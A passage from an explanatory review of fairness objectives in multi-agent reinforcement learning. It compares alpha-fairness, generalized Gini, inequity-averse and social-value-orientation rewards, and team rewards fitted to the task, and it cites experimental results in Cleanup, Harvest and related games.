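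However, alpha-fairness depends heavily on where zero is set. The logarithm requires positive returns, so designers often add a constant to every return, which reduces the priority given to the agent with less. In the one-off game, adding 2 to every payoff turns exploitation into (9, 3) and mutual cooperation into (5, 5). The products are 27 and 25, so exploitation now has the higher Nash welfare.

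### The generalized Gini objective

The other main family is generalized Gini objectives, which weight returns by rank. Equal weights give the plain sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives maximin. If each weight is much larger than the next, the objective approaches leximin, which compares the worst-off agents first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on.

With two agents, the objective has a simple form. Let g be the weight on the worse-off agent, between ½ and 1, and let 1 − g be the weight on the other. Then

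W = average return − (g − ½) × gap between the returns.

For (7, 1) and g = 2/3, this gives 4 − 1/6 × 6 = 3, the same score as mutual cooperation. So in the one-off game, cooperation scores higher only if the designer gives the worse-off agent more than two thirds of the weight.

Under the Gini objective, the worse-off agent's weight is the same whether it trails by 0.1 or by 100, whereas under alpha-fairness its weight grows with the ratio between the returns. The Gini objective also works with negative returns, and adding a constant to everyone's return doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. It is therefore easier to use for tasks such as traffic control, where the reward is often the negative of the waiting time. Unlike alpha-fairness, it can't be written as a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's return.

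The families compare as follows on the principles from economics:

| Objective | Pareto principle | Effect of moving return from a better-off to a worse-off agent | Negative returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Satisfied | None | Allowed |
| Alpha-fairness, c above 0 | Satisfied | Raises the objective | Not allowed |
| Generalized Gini, positive and strictly falling weights | Satisfied | Raises the objective | Allowed |
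| Maximin | Weak form only | Raises the objective or leaves it unchanged | Allowed |
| Leximin | Satisfied | Raises the ranking | Allowed |

The weak Pareto principle, as defined in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025), requires only that a gain for every agent count as an improvement. Maximin satisfies this weak form but not the full principle. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) similarly notes that alpha-fairness objectives strictly between the sum and maximin all reward equalising transfers, while the sum and maximin satisfy only the weak form of the transfer principle. Even a designer who cares a great deal about the worst-off agent therefore has good reasons to choose an objective short of maximin.

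### The training rule

Both families fit into ordinary training with one change. Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the agents' expected returns, and let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in their policies. Training moves θ in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. By the chain rule,

∇W = (∂W/∂J₁) ∇J₁ + … + (∂W/∂Jₙ) ∇Jₙ.

Here ∇Jᵢ is the direction that increases agent i's return fastest, and ∂W/∂Jᵢ is the rate at which the group objective rises with that return. The group's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the agents' gradients, with ∂W/∂Jᵢ as the weights. Agent i's weight is 1 under the plain sum, 1/Jᵢ under Nash welfare, and 1/Jᵢ^c under alpha-fairness. Under the Gini objective, it is the value assigned to the agent's current rank. Under maximin, it is 1 for the worst-off agent and 0 for the rest.

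Suppose two agents have expected returns of 7 and 1, and a small change in their policies would lower the first by 0.10 and raise the second by 0.06. The sum would fall by 0.04, so training on the sum would discourage the change. The sum of logarithms would change by about −0.10/7 + 0.06/1 = +0.046, so training on Nash welfare would encourage it. A Gini objective with weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher would also rise, but only by about 0.007.

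Most current algorithms learn from an action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than what the agent would normally do in that situation. Xu and colleagues prove that maximising Nash welfare requires dividing each agent's advantage by its expected return at the start of the episode and adding up the results. If a harvester expects 10 apples and a cleaner expects 1, an action that brings the cleaner an extra apple is reinforced ten times as much as one that does the same for the harvester. Expected returns change during training, so an agent that catches up loses its priority.

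Members of the same research group extended the method to other values of c in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026). The agents update one after another, each taking account of the changes already made. The researchers prove that no round of updates lowers the group objective, and that training tends towards joint policies that no agent can improve by changing its own behaviour alone. The proof assumes positive rewards and agents that see the full state. In their experiments, performance deteriorated when c was above 1. With returns of 10 and 1 and c = 2, the worse-off agent's gradient has a hundred times the weight of the other's. If that agent has failed to explore, everyone's training depends on its poor information. Objectives close to maximin are therefore harder to train on than the theory suggests.

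### Experiments with rank weights

Zimmer and colleagues presented one of the first general methods of this kind in 2021, and later papers still use it as a baseline. They call it SOTO, for self-oriented and team-oriented, because each agent has two policies. The self-oriented policy learns to raise the agent's own return. The team-oriented policy learns to raise the group objective, and its inputs include the self-oriented policy's suggestion and the neighbours' estimated returns. At first an agent always acts on its self-oriented policy. The probability of doing so then falls steadily to zero halfway through training, because the researchers reason that an agent must know how to earn a return before it can learn to share.

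Zimmer and colleagues tested SOTO mainly on a game called Matthew Effect, in which ten characters modelled on Pac-Man become larger and faster as they collect resources, so an early lead tends to grow. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reported that selfish learners in this game had very unequal incomes, ranging from close to 0 to over 200. Zimmer and colleagues trained SOTO on a Gini objective whose weights halve with each rank, and separately on alpha-fairness with c = 0.9. Under either objective, SOTO's two-policy design achieved a higher total income and a more equal distribution than an ordinary network trained on the same objective.

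They also had nine agents control the traffic lights on a three-by-three grid of intersections. Rewards were negative, so only the Gini objective could be used. Selfish agents did worse than a fixed cycle of lights, while SOTO achieved the lowest waiting times. The benefit came largely from cooperating at all, since a selfish agent can push its queue onto the next intersection.

*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) dropped the second policy. Its algorithm, FAPPO, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. FAPPO multiplies the agents' gradients by Gini weights, and a variant also lets agents exchange information. Both were tested on Matthew Effect and on a small grid where three agents move under random rules. On the grid, they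 had the highest total reward and the lowest relative spread of rewards, and only they raised the minimum reward substantially. SOTO did poorly on the grid, probably because it relies on information about neighbours, which was of little use there.

These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective. FAPPO approximates each agent's own reward with the team's reward. If the estimated returns all come from the same signal, the agents may hardly differ in rank, and the rank weights would then have little effect. Any increase in the total must also come from better learning rather than a better goal, because maximising the plain sum already means maximising the total.

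### Levelling down

A group can become more equal without anyone gaining. Changing (7, 1) to (1, 1) closes the gap, but one agent loses 6 and the other gains nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the "levelling-down objection", the complaint that anyone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in such a change.

The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to every objective that favours worse-off agents. Any objective that satisfies the Pareto principle ranks (7, 1) above (1, 1). For example, Nash welfare scores them 7 and 1, and the Gini objective with g = 2/3 scores them 3 and 1. Maximin scores both at 1, so it neither rewards nor penalises levelling down from the first to the second.

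If a designer subtracts a penalty for inequality without limiting its size, the objective can fall when an agent gains. Suppose the objective for two agents is their average return minus k times the gap between their returns. One more unit for the better-off agent raises the average by ½ and the gap by 1, so the objective falls if k is greater than ½. The Gini objective has the same form with k = g − ½. Since g can't exceed 1, k can't exceed ½, which is the largest value at which a gain to either agent never lowers the objective.

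*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) identifies combining the total with separate measures of inequality as the main alternative to building fairness into a single welfare function. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their method, Fair-PPO, penalises the gap between the average returns of two groups, such as people with and without an impairment. One part of the penalty covers rewards already received, and another covers predicted rewards.

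They tested it in a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. One agent sends patients to wards, another assigns escorts to patients who need help moving, and a third moves doctors between wards. The fairness measure is the gap in reward between patients with and without impaired mobility.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 105.92 | 6.83 |
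| Fair-PPO, weights of 0.25 (past) and 0.5 (predicted) | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, weights of 0.5 (past) and 0.25 (predicted) | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| SOTO trained on Nash welfare | 240.03 | 9.10 |

The smallest gap came with 35% fewer patients treated than under ordinary PPO. SOTO treated more than twice as many as PPO, with a larger gap. We can't tell from the gap alone whether impaired patients gained, and the gap shrinks if everyone's reward falls by the same proportion. Most patients would presumably choose the hospital that treats 240 people a day. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, since SOTO also has a different network and far outperformed even PPO, which has no fairness term to limit its performance. But it still shows why a small gap is a poor goal by itself. The milder penalty narrowed the gap slightly with almost no loss of performance, so the danger is in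 making the penalty too large and looking only at the gap.

An objective can satisfy the Pareto principle and still favour a bad trade. Maximin ranks (1.1, 1.1) above (7, 1), which means taking 5.9 from one agent to give the other 0.1. This isn't levelling down, because the worse-off agent gains, but few people would want it. Nash welfare ranks (7, 1) higher, because an equal outcome would have to give each agent a return of at least 2.65 to be preferred.

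### Like agents, unlike treatment

Other critics accept the aim of fairness but doubt that a single score can achieve it. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues argue in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, a 2026 conference paper, that such scores hide which agents fall behind. Suppose two similar agents get returns of (7, 1) in one episode and (1, 7) in the next. An objective that sorts the returns gives each episode the same score as it would if the returns were (7, 1) both times, even though the same agent would then get the worse treatment in both episodes.

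They propose a different measure, based on how far each agent falls outside a tolerance band around the average. Policy A from the earlier comparison has returns of (10, 10, 1), which average 7. With a tolerance of 20%, the band runs from 5.6 to 8.4, and the agents lie outside it by 1.6, 1.6 and 4.6. The measure is the amount that would have to move between agents to make these distances equal, which here is 2. The agents then maximise their total return subject to a cap on this measure, with a penalty that grows for as long as they exceed the cap.

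One of their tests strongly supports the criticism. Four agents shared a single server, and SOTO, trained on a Gini objective designed to favour worse-off agents, kept the server busy 99% of the time. But the most successful agent got 0.98 of the server's time and the least successful got 0.00. Adding the cap to SOTO reduced the top share to 0.85 but left the minimum at 0.00. The cap worked better with an older method called FEN, where the top share fell from 0.62 to 0.52, the minimum rose from 0.03 to 0.05, and use of the server increased slightly.

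But the monopoly scores poorly on the Gini objective itself. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, it scores about 0.06, while an equal split of the same server time scores 0.23. The agents failed to maximise their objective, so the result counts against the training method. In the same kind of task, Zimmer and colleagues found that the most equal results came from agents trained on the Gini objective with a central critic, a component that sees every agent's information during training.

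The problem of the repeated loser also has a simpler remedy, which is to average each agent's returns over many episodes before applying the objective. Two episodes of (7, 1) still average (7, 1), with a product of 7, while alternating between (7, 1) and (1, 7) averages (4, 4), with a product of 16, so a single score can distinguish the two patterns. The measure proposed by Nguyen and colleagues is also a single number, and it stays the same when agents swap places, although they report alongside it which agents lie outside the band. It also fails for two agents. Both are always equally far from their average, so their excesses are equal and the measure is 0 for (10, 0) just as it is for (5, 5). Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish excesses above the average from those below it, and they suggest measuring the two separately.

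The criticism gives designers a good reason to check each agent's return after training, whatever the objective. It also points to a limit of objectives that treat agents alike. They rank the returns (7, 1) and (1, 7) equally, so if two identical agents meet only once and those are the best outcomes available, one must get less even though nothing distinguishes it from the other. Choosing between the outcomes by coin toss would at least give both agents the same expected return.

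## The case for making each agent averse to inequality

The objectives so far assign a score to the agents' final returns. A designer can also change the reward each agent learns from, so that the reward falls when the agent's return differs from the others'. The main aim is to encourage cooperation. If an agent loses reward by getting ahead of its neighbours, it has less reason to stay in the orchard while they clean the river.

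### The Fehr-Schmidt reward

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games about money. With n agents, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × (the total amount by which other agents are ahead of i) − β/(n − 1) × (the total amount by which i is ahead of other agents).

The weight α is often called envy and the weight β guilt. Policy C from the earlier comparison has returns of (12, 4, 3). The agent with 4 is 8 behind one agent and 1 ahead of the other, so if α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, its utility is 4 − 0.25 × 8 − 0.125 × 1 = 1.875. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so their α is larger than their β.

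*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) works out what these terms do to a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the utilities are:

| Own move, other's move | Selfish | β = 0.5, α = 0 | β = 0.5, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

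Guilt removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator once β reaches 0.4. But no amount of guilt makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector, and envy makes doing so worse. Mutual defection is equal, so neither term penalises it. Inequity-averse players therefore have two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they may end up defecting. By contrast, adding two thirds of the other player's payoff to one's own made cooperation dominant in the same game.

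### Comparing agents over time

The formula needs a change before it can work in a game like Cleanup, where agents eat apples at different moments, because comparing rewards step by step would penalise taking turns. Hughes and colleagues solved this in 2018 by giving each agent a trace, a running total of its rewards that fades over time:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent's reward at each step is rᵢ(t) minus the envy and guilt penalties, which are now calculated from the differences between agents' traces. Suppose γλ is 0.95. If two agents take turns eating one apple per step, their traces settle about 0.5 apart. If only one agent eats, still every other step, its trace rises to about 10 while the other's stays at 0.

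Each apple stays in the trace for a while, so the agent loses reward for it repeatedly. At γλ = 0.95, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the gaps over time. With a guilt weight of only 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone then loses about 0.05 × 20 = 1 per apple, which cancels the reward for eating it and can be enough to stop the agent eating.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

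Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and in a second game, Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if two are, 0.5% if one is, and 0% if none are. An agent gains by eating the last apples in an area, but the group then gets no more apples there for the rest of the episode.

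Guilt helped more in Cleanup, and envy helped more in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to keep the river clean, with two of them doing much of the cleaning, and collected far more apples than selfish groups. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, even when all five agents had it, while one envious agent in a group of five improved them a lot.

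An agent in Cleanup can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, it would have to leave the right apples uneaten, and the gap between agents is a poor guide to which apples to leave. Envy works through punishment. With α = 5 and five agents, an envious agent loses 1.25 reward at every step for each apple by which another agent leads, until the lead fades. A fine takes only 1 from the sender and 50 from the target, so the envious agent learns to fine whoever eats too fast, and the others learn to eat more slowly. In Cleanup, however, fining free-riders doesn't make cleaning itself more rewarding.

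Hughes and colleagues suspected that the penalties help mainly because they arrive early. The damage from overeating or neglecting the river appears much later, when it is hard for a learning algorithm to connect it to its cause, while the guilt or envy penalty arrives almost at once. To test this, they delayed the penalties, and guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, nor envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that the penalties improve learning, and it suggests that the agents' concern for equality matters partly because of its timing.

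Both methods have serious drawbacks. Each successful fine lowers the group's total reward by 51, the equivalent of leaving 51 apples uneaten, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient". Guilt avoids that waste, but they concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit. By their theoretical argument, guilt also works only if enough of the group already cooperates. Suppose that in the short run a free-rider earns d and a cooperator earns less, c. If a share p of a large group cooperates, the free-rider's guilt is β × p × (d − c), so cooperating leaves an agent better off only if β × p is more than 1. With an effective guilt weight of 2, for example, over half of the group must already be cooperating.

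They also built a two-player game in which one agent starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can press a button that destroys all the apples the richer one hasn't yet collected, without gaining any itself. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents did, which is a pure case of levelling down.

### From individual aversion to rank weights

Although each agent has its own penalty, the utilities add up to a familiar group objective. Suppose all agents have the same α and β. When we add their utilities, the gap between any two agents appears twice, multiplied by α for the agent behind and by β for the agent ahead:

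U₁ + … + Uₙ = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) − (α + β)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the gaps between all pairs)

Now sort the returns from worst to best. The agent in position k is ahead of k − 1 agents and behind n − k, so raising its return by one unit widens k − 1 gaps and narrows n − k. Its weight in the combined objective is therefore

1 − (α + β) × (2k − n − 1)/(n − 1).

The worst-off agent gets a weight of 1 + α + β, the best-off agent gets 1 − α − β, and the weights fall in equal steps in between. As long as α + β is between 0 and 1, this is a generalized Gini objective. With three agents and α + β = 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These are three times the weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 used in the first comparison, so policies A, B and C rank in the same order.

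If α + β is greater than 1, the best-off agent's weight is negative, and the objective violates the Pareto principle. Hughes and colleagues report their strongest results at α = 5 (envy) and β = 0.05 (guilt). If those weights applied to whole returns, the summed utility of five agents would fall by 4.05 whenever the best-off agent gained one unit, and by 1.525 whenever the second-best-off agent did. They mostly describe guilt and envy as separate treatments, so it is unclear whether any agent had both weights at once, but envy of 5 alone gives the best-off agent a weight of −4. Applying the weights to reward traces instead of whole returns lowers the threshold below 1. If the same agent stays ahead throughout and γλ is 0.95, its weight turns negative once α + β exceeds about 0.05.

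Hughes and colleagues judged success mainly by apples collected, and they used the penalties to increase that number, not because they wanted the best-off agent to lose. A designer who wants the highest total can likewise train inequity-averse agents, so the success of such agents isn't by itself a reason to reject the sum as a group objective.

Inequity-averse agents also do not work together to maximise their summed utility. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 0.5 and α = 0, the summed utility is 6 if both players cooperate, 2.5 if one defects and 2 if both do. If each player received that sum as a team reward, either one would raise it by switching from mutual defection to cooperation. But a player that receives only its own utility would drop from 1 to 0 by switching. Separate learners can therefore fail to maximise the rank-weighted objective, even though it describes what they would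 want as a group.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. They express the division of rewards as an angle, θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward). An agent that gets everything sees an angle of 0°, equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that gets nothing while others earn sees 90°. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is

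rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w here sets the size of the penalty.

Like inequity aversion, this penalises a division of rewards that differs from the target. It ignores the size of the total reward, since 1 apple each and 100 apples each both give an angle of 45°. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

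| Target angles | Cleanup, total return | Cleanup, equality | Harvest, total return | Harvest, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

Agents that aimed for equal shares collected almost no apples in Cleanup. Purely altruistic groups collected more but divided the returns unequally, because most agents served the group while a few specialised in eating. The varied population did best in Cleanup on both measures. McKee and colleagues credit its diversity, but they didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the average angle could explain much of the gain. At an average of 45°, where they tested both uniform and varied populations, variety raised the total only from 1.1 to 6.3 in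 Cleanup and from 666 to 764 in Harvest. They also chose w by testing altruistic populations, which may have disadvantaged the others.

Later researchers still use social value orientation as a comparison method, and Guo and colleagues include it in SocialJax. But the name refers to two different rewards, the angle penalty and a vector projection that *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes. The linear form of the projection adds the agent's own reward times the cosine of the target angle to the others' average reward times the sine. Because the weights are fixed, this reward expresses altruism but no separate preference for equality. If every agent has the same target angle, their linear rewards add up to a multiple of the total return.

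### Has the result held?

A direct test against the sum gave a discouraging answer. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Harvest and in a harder Cleanup where the cleaning action failed half the time. They measured total reward per step:

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
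| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Inequity-averse agents did slightly better than selfish agents in Cleanup and worse in Harvest. Agents trained on the shared total did better than inequity-averse agents in both games, but they divided the Cleanup apples far less equally, with an equality score of 0.06 compared with 0.60 for inequity-averse agents.

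The method that did best was also non-additive. In Cleanup, each agent weighted its own return at 0.3 and its partner's at 0.7, and combined them using a power function from the same family as alpha-fairness, with a curvature of 0.8. These agents also used future returns, while the inequity-averse agents used past rewards, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the fairness term. But altruism seems to have mattered, since varying the strength of the fairness term had no significant effect on how much the pairs cleaned.

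The most thorough recent test is by Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They rebuilt Hughes and colleagues' agents with a newer learning algorithm, tuned each method on three random seeds, and then trained it from scratch on eight others. The table shows the apples collected in Cleanup, with the poorest agent's return in brackets.

| Training reward | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
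|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 373 (48) | 248 (5) | 313 (5) |
| Inequity aversion | 820 (216) | 964 (96) | 345 (11) |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' | 1,010 (0) | 1,530 (0) | 2,609 (0) |
| Inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead | 664 (160) | 1,353 (252) | 1,006 (100) |

The original result held with three agents and with five, the number Hughes and colleagues used. With seven, inequity aversion was hardly better than selfishness. Rewarding agents for the others' gains always produced the most apples but left at least one agent with nothing.

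Whether that is a good trade depends on the group objective. With three agents, the returns were (585, 425, 0) under the shared reward and (361, 243, 216) under inequity aversion. The sum is 190 apples higher under the shared reward. The rank-weighted objective derived above is higher under inequity aversion once α + β exceeds about 0.43. At that threshold, a gain to the worst-off agent counts about two and a half times as much as an equal gain to the best-off.

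Mohamed and colleagues attribute the original method's weakness to its backward-looking traces. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it. Agents that have just eaten look rich by comparison, and if their guilt weight is large, they stop eating altogether. With three and seven agents, the tuned weights were only 0.03 for guilt and zero for envy.

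In the last row of the table, each agent estimates the others' rewards from what it would have earned in their place, and adds a prediction of what they are about to earn. With five agents, this version yielded 40% more apples than the original, and the agents split both the apples and the cleaning about equally. But when agents could see only a small window of the map, the predictions became misleading, and agents in the simplest version collected nothing.

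The finding about envy has held up less well. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish groups. Only fines can produce a total that low. The margin of error is 4,576 either way, so some groups must have done far worse than others. The groups differed in size and training method from those of 2018, but the risk is the same one Hughes and colleagues had identified, that agents destroy far more through fines than they could gain from apples.

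Problems also arise when agents differ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in Harvest, half earning 0.5 per apple and half earning 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving because they were constantly penalised for being behind. Under social value orientation, the low earners fired a beam that temporarily removes its target from the game, mainly at high earners. The team improved cooperation by rescaling each agent's trace to the range between the lowest and highest values it had reached, and by letting agents that affect others more carry a larger penalty. The rescaling stops agents from punishing a difference that nobody can remove, but it also means that an agent earning three times as much as another can count as its equal.

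Guilt lowers the total return when there is no dilemma to solve. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026), one of two agents chooses between a safe payment for both and a lottery in which each draws separately. A chooser that picks the lottery loses reward if its partner gets less than the lottery's average. The penalty raised the share of safe choices from 10% to 46%, close to the human rate of 48%, and reduced inequality, but the total return fell from 22.7 to 18.4. The evidence is weak because each setting had only one training run and the human data behind the guilt weight were not statistically significant.

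### Language models

Some language models already behave as if they were averse to inequality. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had Google's Gemma play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Gemma made generous offers but accepted almost anything, which corresponds to an envy weight α of about 0.45 and a guilt weight β of about 0.54. Most people, by contrast, show more envy than guilt. Because Gemma's two weights add to almost 1, the summed utility of two such agents would hardly rise when the richer one gained.

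Models may also pay to punish unfairness towards others. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model watched one player split $30 with another and could give up part of its own $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several models, including GPT-4o, often did so. The second player gained nothing from this, so the punishment could help only by deterring unfair splits later.

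Developers can also train such preferences into a model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a utility function with terms for envy, guilt and how well a strategy would work if the other player adopted it too. This last, Kantian term could help where guilt fails, because it gives a player a reason to leave mutual defection even though the players' payoffs are already equal.

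But cooperative tendencies may not survive further training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that models which began by cooperating became opportunistic when reinforcement learning rewarded each for its own payoff. They then used an algorithm that takes account of how the other agent is learning. Agents trained with it achieved higher joint payoffs in three two-player dilemmas and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. Hughes and colleagues had acknowledged that their own agents penalised for earning more than others were vulnerable to such exploitation.

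In the OpenSocialJax tests by Guo and colleagues, no model fully resolved the dilemma in either Cleanup or Harvest. One agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". These agents saw only their own apple rewards. To make them averse to inequality, a designer would first have to show them the other agents' rewards or have them estimate those rewards.

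## The case for fitting the objective to the task

Objectives that favour worse-off agents make sense only if it matters how each agent fares, and often it doesn't. For example, when several robots search for a lost hiker, the search isn't unfair just because one robot finds nothing. If the agents are parts of one team, a designer can set fairness aside and choose the objective that matches how the agents' contributions produce the result. Those contributions often combine non-additively.

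### One success or an unbroken chain

Suppose a lost hiker is in one of two valleys, with a 60% chance of being in the first and a 40% chance of being in the second. Two robots each search one valley, and each earns 1 if it finds the hiker. If both search the first valley, their expected total is 1.2, but they rescue the hiker 60% of the time. If they split up, the expected total falls to 1, but one of them always finds the hiker. The sum gives a second discovery as much credit as the first, although it adds nothing to the rescue. The expected maximum of the two returns equals the chance of a rescue, which is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

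On an assembly line, every item has to pass through every stage, so the slowest stage limits the output. If the numbers for policies A (10, 10, 1), B (6, 6, 6) and C (12, 4, 3) were the hourly capacities of three stages, the lines would produce 1, 6 and 3 items an hour. The right objective is then the minimum, because it equals the line's output. Maximin uses the same formula, but the usual reason for it is concern for the worst-off agent.

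Neither example contradicts Harsanyi's theorem. If both robots received a return of 1 when the team found the hiker and 0 otherwise, adding their returns would rank the search plans correctly. The mistake was to add up individual scores that don't measure the team's success. So this is a case against building a team reward by adding up local scores, and a designer can accept it while still adding up the returns of agents whose interests matter separately.

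### Efforts, tasks and curvature

Many teams have several tasks to cover at once. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams in which each agent has one unit of effort to divide among the tasks. An inner function T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the task scores into the team reward:

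team reward = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M))

If one capable agent is enough for a task, such as finding an object, T is the maximum. If every task has to be done, U is the minimum.

They ask when specialists can earn more than a team whose members all divide their effort in the same way. The answer depends on what they call curvature, which here means how a function responds when its inputs become more unequal but keep the same total. The maximum and the sum of squares rise with inequality, while the minimum and the sum of square roots rise with equality. A plain sum doesn't change. Amir and colleagues prove three results:

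- If the inner function strictly rises with inequality, and the team reward rises with every task score, specialists do better. The exception is when identical agents do best by all putting their whole effort into a single task.
- If the inner function rises with equality or doesn't respond to it, specialists have no advantage.
- If the outer function strictly rises with inequality, and the task scores always add up to the same total, specialists again have no advantage. The best plan is to put everything into one task, and identical agents can do that.

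The proof of the first result starts from the best plan for identical agents. It keeps the total effort on each task the same but concentrates that effort in fewer agents, which raises the task scores.

In an example with four agents and four tasks, each task's score is the largest share of effort any agent gives it (the inner function is the maximum), and the team reward is the lowest task score (the outer function is the minimum). If the agents are identical, they all split their effort the same way. Their four shares add up to 1, so the lowest score, and therefore the team reward, is at most 1/4. If each agent specialises in a different task, every task scores 1 and so the team reward is 1, a gain of 3/4 from specialising. If agents can't split their effort, identical agents all choose the same task, the other three tasks score 0, and the gain rises to 1.

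With sums at both levels, the four agents would supply 4 units of effort and receive a reward of 4 whether they covered every task or all worked on one, so training would not push them to spread out. Adding across tasks is harmless in this example, since an outer average with an inner maximum also gives a gain of 3/4. The problem comes from adding the agents' efforts within a task. Level-based foraging, a common test game, has the same structure. The team's reward is the sum of the values of the food items it collects, but a level 2 item is worth nothing until two level 1 agents stand on it together.

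### Do learning agents specialise?

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams whose agents had separate neural networks and teams whose agents shared one. They used the effort game with four agents and four tasks, then a navigation game, in which an agent's effort on a goal is its relative closeness to that goal, and a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees. The table shows how much more the teams with separate networks earned. The reward scales differ, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

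| Inner function, outer function | Effort game, divisible effort | Effort game, all-or-nothing effort | Goal capture | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, minimum | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 3.47 |
| Maximum, average | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average, minimum | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| Average, average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The all-or-nothing results match the predictions exactly, and the 0.69 and 0.72 are close to the predicted 0.75. Efforts in tag are also all-or-nothing, because a chaser has either caught an escapee or not. The same three combinations gave positive gains there, but the 0.36 varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. In goal capture with an inner maximum and an outer minimum, agents with a shared network steered towards the midpoint between two goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each.

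In a football drill, the researchers added the two-level reward to the game's ordinary reward. The gain was 1.76 when the inner level used a maximum and the outer level a minimum, and about zero when both used minimums. The theory can therefore be a useful guide even when it describes only part of the reward.

Agents that share a network can sometimes still specialise. In goal capture, the gain from separate networks shrank when agents could sense each other from further away, because agents with the same network could use what they sensed to choose different goals.

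The researchers also let an algorithm adjust the curvature of both functions to maximise the gain from specialising. Starting from plain averages or sums, it found an inner function that rises with inequality and an outer one that rises with equality, as the theory predicts. However, a large gain from specialising isn't a reason to choose an objective. The rescue team should split up because of where the hiker might be. If the task needed both robots in one valley, rewarding them for splitting up would be a mistake. The theory assumes that agents are interchangeable and that the reward never falls when an agent works harder. Amir and colleagues note that some tasks, such as several robots handling an object, may not fit their framework.

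### Training on the best of several attempts

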